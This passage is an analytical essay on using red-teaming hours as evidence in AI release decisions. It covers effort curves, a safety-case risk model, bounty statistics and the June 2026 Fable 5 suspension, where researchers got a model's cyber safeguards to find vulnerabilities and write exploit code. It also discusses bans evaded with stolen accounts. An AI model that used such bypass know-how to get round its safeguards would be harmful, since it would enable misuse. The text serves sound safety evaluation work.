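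Strong classifiers may leave an attacker with little to gain from that phase. Sharma and colleagues report that none of the successful attacks in the 2024 bounty used the established universal jailbreaks. Participants therefore probably spent most of their useful hours in the innovative phase, for which Jonsson and Olovsson do not report a constant rate. UK AISI's times for Models A and B also seem to come from different phases, since its expert used a publicly known flaw against Model A but had to invent an attack on Model B.

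If the three phases apply to jailbreaks, the effort curve would start almost flat, rise steeply and then level off. A short programme might cover only the flat beginning, which would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Extrapolating from the steep middle section to predict later success would make them look weaker than they are.

The comparison is limited because the students were attacking ordinary networks with many separate weaknesses, and the exponential result concerns the time between one breach and the next. A red-teamer looking for a universal jailbreak may succeed only once or not at all, so the time to a first success matters more. The phases are also only a hypothesis based on a small number of students.

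The pilot shows that good data on effort is hard to collect. Some students left out planning time and so understated their hours. Sharma and colleagues worried about the opposite error in their own survey. Other students worked on several attacks in parallel and couldn't say how long each had taken. Some stopped once they had full control of the server, so later breaches became rarer partly because successful attackers had left.

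The organisers initially set no end date because they feared that a deadline would change how people behaved. After about five weeks, activity was so low that they announced one to motivate the students. A fixed deadline is convenient for estimating an effort curve because it censors people regardless of how close they are to succeeding, but people may abandon slow, promising ideas when they know that time is short.

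Later researchers tried to replace a single rate with a model that took the attacker into account. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) combines three processes to estimate the expected time to break into part of a system, based on the attacker's skill and the number of known vulnerabilities. A similar model might work for jailbreaks, but a newly designed classifier has no public list of known weaknesses to start from.

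### Power laws for automated attacks

Researchers have fitted power laws to the results of some automated attacks, which can try thousands of variations of the same request. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the share of requests that still failed would shrink exponentially as the number of attempts grew. Under a power law, it shrinks much more slowly, falling by the same factor each time the number of attempts increases tenfold.

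Differences in difficulty are enough to produce this pattern, because easy questions are answered early and hard ones remain. Suppose that a program attacks many questions, and that its chance of success per attempt is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across them. After N attempts on each question, the share still unanswered is 1/(N + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. If every question instead had the average chance of 50%, only 0.2% would remain unanswered after nine attempts.

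People also vary in skill, and questions vary in difficulty, so a human effort curve could flatten in the same way. But a power law fitted to a program can't replace human data. A program that samples at random doesn't get better with practice, and each of its attempts uses about the same resources. A person may spend a day sending hundreds of failed queries and then have an idea that makes the next one succeed. Researchers can also easily run a program 10,000 times to see which curve fits, whereas no bug bounty or public challenge has reported more than four universal jailbreaks of one system.

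### The data needed to fit a human curve

To estimate an effort curve, an analyst needs one record for each participant, including those who failed. Each record should contain:

- the active hours until the participant succeeded or stopped;
- the reason for stopping, such as boredom, lack of time, the end of the programme or a belief that the system was unbreakable;
- the active hours at which the participant first passed one question, two questions, and so on;
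- a measure of skill from before the start, such as an application score or a history of successful jailbreaks;
- whether the participant worked in a team, and if so, the hours of everyone in it;
- the hours before and after each change to the prizes, the feedback or the safeguards.

A developer could publish these records without names or prompts. For a bounty like the one in 2024, the table would have 183 rows. Readers could then draw the Kaplan–Meier curve, see whether the rate rose or fell, and compare beginners with experts. To protect privacy, the developer could round the hours and group the measures of skill.

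Even with complete records, an analyst can't estimate an effort curve well from too few successes. If the success rate is constant, the analyst needs about eight successes to estimate it to within a factor of two, and more to determine whether it changes over time. An organiser can get useful information sooner from partial successes. Far more people passed the early levels of the February 2025 demo than the last one. Curves for the early levels would show whether people speed up or slow down as they go on, although the pattern might be different for the last level.

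The organiser must also decide how to divide the hours. If 400 people work ten hours each and nobody succeeds, the 95% upper bound on a similar person's chance of success within ten hours is 0.7%. If 20 people work 200 hours each and nobody succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success within 200 hours is 14%. Both programmes take 4,000 hours, but only the second provides direct evidence about what a person can do in 200 hours.

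## Using the hours in a release decision

Even if a developer knew exactly how long attackers would need to break its safeguards, it would still have to decide whether that was long enough. A safeguard that takes a hundred hours to break might stop a curious amateur but not someone who has been planning an attack for a year. The decision also depends on how many people would try, how much harm they could do, and what the developer could do about a jailbreak after release.

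### From red-teaming hours to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could use red-teaming results to reach a decision. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Here the developer argues that its model adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm per year. The attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

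Red-teaming hours matter only if the model would be dangerous without safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes an inability safety case, which relies on the model lacking the skill to cause the harm, from a control safety case, which relies on measures that prevent misuse. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer has already found that the model would be dangerous without safeguards, so the developer needs a control safety case.

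First, experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the path to the harm. The crucial assumption is that these requests are representative. If a real attacker could succeed with easier requests, the measured hours will be too high.

Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered. The developer draws a curve for each person showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time, so a total pooled across the team is not enough. This step depends mostly on the red-teamers being more capable than the novices they stand in for, and at least as motivated. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them bonuses for success, and make sure none of them owns shares in the developer. They would also let the team search for months and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a criminal could.

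These curves account for attacks that a search for universal jailbreaks can miss. Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 questions. Finding a universal jailbreak that yields all the answers might take 100 hours, while jailbreaking the model separately for each question, at an hour and a half each, would take 90. A bounty that looked only for universal jailbreaks could report none and miss this faster route.

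Third, the developer adds the time that attackers would lose to account bans. In the main test, it tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds time to their score, but lets them continue. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks. This step is weakest for illegal methods, such as using stolen identities, because the team can't try them and has to rely on experts' estimates.

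The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the number of hours anyone worked. The forecast depends on the shape of that extension, which the data can't confirm. Clymer and colleagues consider extending the curves so difficult that they recommend testing continuously after release instead of relying on a single forecast.

Finally, an "uplift model" converts the hours into risk. For a given version of the assistant, the expected harm per year is

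R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep going. Safeguards change only p(t). If an attacker needs r answers and can use Q of them per day, the work takes r/Q days with an unguarded model. With safeguards it takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent on jailbreaking, and leads to the same chance of success. The developer calculates R with the guarded model and subtracts the risk that would exist if it released no model at all.

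For example, suppose that ten novices a year attempt an attack. With an unguarded model, each has a 10% chance of success after 20 days and no chance before then. If half of them persist for 20 days, the model predicts 0.5 successful attacks a year. Now suppose that safeguards add 40 days of jailbreaking and only 5% of novices would persist for 60 days. The prediction falls to 0.05 a year. If 20% would persist that long, the same red-teaming results give a prediction of 0.2 a year, four times as high. How long novices would persist is therefore the most important assumption in this step, and it comes from a survey of experts.

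Clymer and colleagues also simulate what would happen if someone found a universal jailbreak after release. With their example settings, risk takes three months to rise above the threshold, because a novice needs time to carry out an attack even with full access. A developer that promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would act in time. They assume the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, which is doubtful if the jailbreak is in the news.

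Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and it does not suit harms that need only a few answers or can happen within days. Its main benefit is that it makes a developer state assumptions that other experts can challenge, such as "5% of novices would persist for 60 days," whereas a regulator can dispute little about "3,000 hours" alone.

### Ten steps at 60% each

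Anthropic tried to connect its bounty to real harm with a much simpler calculation. The earlier calculation, in which a 60% chance of a full answer at each of ten steps gave a 0.6% chance of ten full answers, treats partial answers as worthless. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues instead assume that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. The average chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%, and the chance of completing all ten steps is about 7%, compared with 60% for an unguarded model.

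The safeguards thus make success about eight times less likely over ten steps. Over 50 steps, the same multiplication gives a reduction of about 36,000 times, and Sharma and colleagues report a median of about 100,000 from random sampling. These figures come almost entirely from multiplying the same small disadvantage 50 times, so they depend on the steps being independent.

The table shows how the chance of ten full answers changes under other assumptions. In every row, an attacker who tries each question once gets six of the ten answers on average.

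| Assumption | Chance of full answers to all ten questions |
|---|---|
| Independent steps, one try at each | 0.6% |
| Independent steps, two tries at each | 17% |
| Independent steps, three tries at each | 52% |
| One attacker in 20 has a universal jailbreak; the rest face independent steps | 5.4% |
| An attacker's method works on all ten questions or on none | 60% |
| Six questions always yield an answer and four never do | 0% |

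Retrying has a large effect because a failed try takes the attacker little effort. If every try is independent, an attacker who keeps going needs only about 17 tries on average to collect all ten answers. But a novice may not recognise which answers are good enough, and each failure could draw attention to the account.

The fourth row is the most relevant to universal jailbreaks. Only 5% of attackers have one, but they account for more than 90% of the successes. A developer that used the average success rate would miss most of the risk.

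The last row is probably closer to what happened in the bounty than the first. Even with many retries, the best participant fully answered only six of the ten questions. The resulting 60% is the share of questions that one person managed to answer, not the chance of success on a single try, so neither the 0.6% nor the 52% is a forecast.

### What changes after release

Real attackers face obstacles that contests usually remove, most clearly account bans. Someone who worked for 30 hours at the average pace of the participants who attacked Anthropic's production classifiers would send about 3,400 queries. At those participants' minimum refusal rate of 5%, at least 170 would be refused. If the developer banned an account after every 20 refusals, the attacker would lose eight accounts. Replacing them would add 40 hours of work at five hours per account, but only two hours if the attacker could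 obtain stolen accounts in 15 minutes each.

Bans and monitoring also hinder the search for a jailbreak more than its use, since a finished jailbreak may not trigger the classifiers at all. Developers therefore look for successful attacks afterwards. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and admits that the policy has real drawbacks for its relations with customers. Its standing bounty is meant to test its monitoring as well as its classifiers, but Anthropic does not explain in the programme's rules how it measures this.

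Rapid fixes can multiply the effort an attacker needs. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 100 hours to find, an attacker can use three answers a day, and the developer fixes every jailbreak within a day of its first use. The attacker gets three answers from each jailbreak, so 60 answers would require 20 jailbreaks and 2,000 hours. Without fixes, 100 hours would be enough. Clymer and colleagues similarly assume that novices don't benefit from asking more than a fixed number of questions per day. But an attacker who knew all 60 questions in advance could ask them on the first day and save the answers.

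A real attacker also lacks the contest's grader. To imitate this, Clymer and colleagues suggest heavily penalising red-teamers for each wrong answer they submit, because a novice who followed wrong instructions would lose time. The method works only if the red-teamers don't already know the answers, and regular participants will eventually learn them.

Real attackers, however, have no deadline, can use any automated tools they like, and are far more numerous. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If just one in 100,000 of 100 million users spent ten hours trying to jailbreak it, that would total 10,000 hours, more than twice the estimate for the 2024 bounty. At the highest discovery rate compatible with that bounty's result, they would find about six universal jailbreaks. A few thousand hours of testing before release can therefore show that a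 universal jailbreak is not easy to find, but it can't show that the public won't find one.

### Finding a jailbreak and copying one

Only the first attacker has to find a universal jailbreak. By Clymer and colleagues' definition, anyone can then apply it automatically or with trivial effort. If finding the jailbreak takes 1,000 hours, copying it takes one hour, and 50 people use it, they spend an average of about 21 hours each.

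Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, published in 2026, has separate criteria for how much effort a jailbreak takes to use once known and how easy it is to obtain. The other two criteria are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many kinds of task it works on. On ease of obtaining, a method that requires months of specialist work scores zero and a public one gets full marks. The same jailbreak could therefore go from zero to full marks on the day somebody posts it, even though the safeguards and the hours needed to discover it haven't changed.

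Some published methods keep working for a long time. 0DIN, which has a commercial interest because it offers a scanner for known jailbreaks, found that 130 jailbreaks from its collection worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. It had to stop testing Fable 5 early, so 11 is a minimum. Anthropic seems to have become better at blocking copied attacks, but the counts don't show whether any of the 11 was universal or provided dangerous help.

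Once a method is public, the hours it took to find no longer measure the barrier to other attackers. They still indicate how long the next one might take to appear after the developer fixes the first. Suppose the public finds a new universal jailbreak 60 days after each fix, and the developer takes 30 days to fix it. A working jailbreak would be available a third of the time. Doubling the time needed to find one would reduce this to a fifth, while fixing each one in two days would reduce it to about 3%. For a product that many people are attacking, fixing jailbreaks quickly can matter more than making them take much longer to find.

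This comparison assumes that the developer learns of each jailbreak immediately, but someone who sells jailbreaks privately has good reason to hide them. To address this, the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case buys jailbreaks itself whenever the black-market price falls to what a novice might pay.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a jailbreak contributed to the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5, a leading model, even though thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Three days after the model's release on 9 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

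According to Anthropic, the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that the order came after officials learned that researchers at Amazon had got past the safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

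Anthropic has an interest in making the jailbreak seem minor, and the government may have had broader reasons for its order. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says that Amazon's chief executive had reportedly raised general concerns with officials about the most capable models. 0DIN instead blames the suspension on a jailbreak that a pseudonymous researcher, Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have found days earlier. That claim is unverified, and Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is better evidence of what prompted the order.

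The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also rejects harmless programming requests more often, and users had already complained about the earlier version, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The response took 18 days, which is within the one-month limit that Clymer and colleagues use as an example but far slower than the daily updates they imagine for routine fixes.

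Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the model's restriction against cyberattacks had been bypassed within days. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, because a restriction can be bypassed without a universal jailbreak. A developer that plans to rely on the absence of universal jailbreaks should find out before release whether its regulator will also define failure as a universal jailbreak.

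### Should release depend on a minimum number of hours?

A regulator could require, for example, 3,000 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak before a developer may release a dangerous model. The best argument for such a rule is that safeguards work by slowing attackers down. A novice who would give up after a week will not succeed if jailbreaking takes a month. A fixed number also prevents a developer from stopping its tests as soon as the results look good, and an inspector can check the hours against the logs. If a specialist finds a universal jailbreak in ten minutes, it is clear without a detailed risk model that the safeguards are weak.

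The best argument against such a requirement is that developers could meet it without making their models safer. At the roughly $19 an hour that the 2024 bounty paid, 3,000 hours would cost about $57,000, which a leading developer could easily afford. The cheapest way to fill them would be to recruit 300 beginners for ten hours each. A developer could also repeat the test and publish only the best result. If the true rate were one universal jailbreak per 3,000 hours, a single test would find none 37% of the time, but at least one of three tests would find none 75% of the time. Even 3,000 hours of honest testing would not measure how quickly the developer could respond to a published jailbreak.

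The argument against using hours in a release decision is stronger when they are the only requirement. They work better as a minimum requirement, because finding a jailbreak quickly is clear evidence of weakness, while failing to find one after many hours can have many causes. A regulator could refuse release if a small group of experts finds a universal jailbreak within a set time, and otherwise examine bans, monitoring and the plan for emergency fixes. The regulator should specify how many people must each work at least 100 hours, not just the total hours, and require the developer to register every test before it starts.

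### A checklist for "N hours, none found"

1. **What did nobody find?** Check how many questions an attack had to answer, in how much detail, and whether the claim covers narrow jailbreaks.
2. **Is this the system on sale?** A result for a prototype, a stricter filter or an earlier version does not carry over to the product.
3. **How many people worked for a long time?** If the developer gives only a total, assume that most participants left early.
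4. **What rate does N rule out?** Only rates above one success per N/3 hours, if the rate is constant.
5. **Could the participants have succeeded?** Look for experienced attackers, worthwhile rewards and access to automated tools.
6. **What did the developer leave out?** Ask about partial attacks, successes attributed to software faults, and jailbreaks found outside the programme.
7. **Did the developer choose N in advance?** If not, ask how many other tests it ran and why it stopped this one.
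8. **Who checked the result?** An outsider should have seen the logs and ruled on the close cases.
9. **Did anyone test bans and monitoring?** If not, give no credit for them beyond what the developer can demonstrate.
10. **What happens when somebody publishes a jailbreak?** The developer should state how quickly it can detect the method, block it and, if necessary, withdraw the model.
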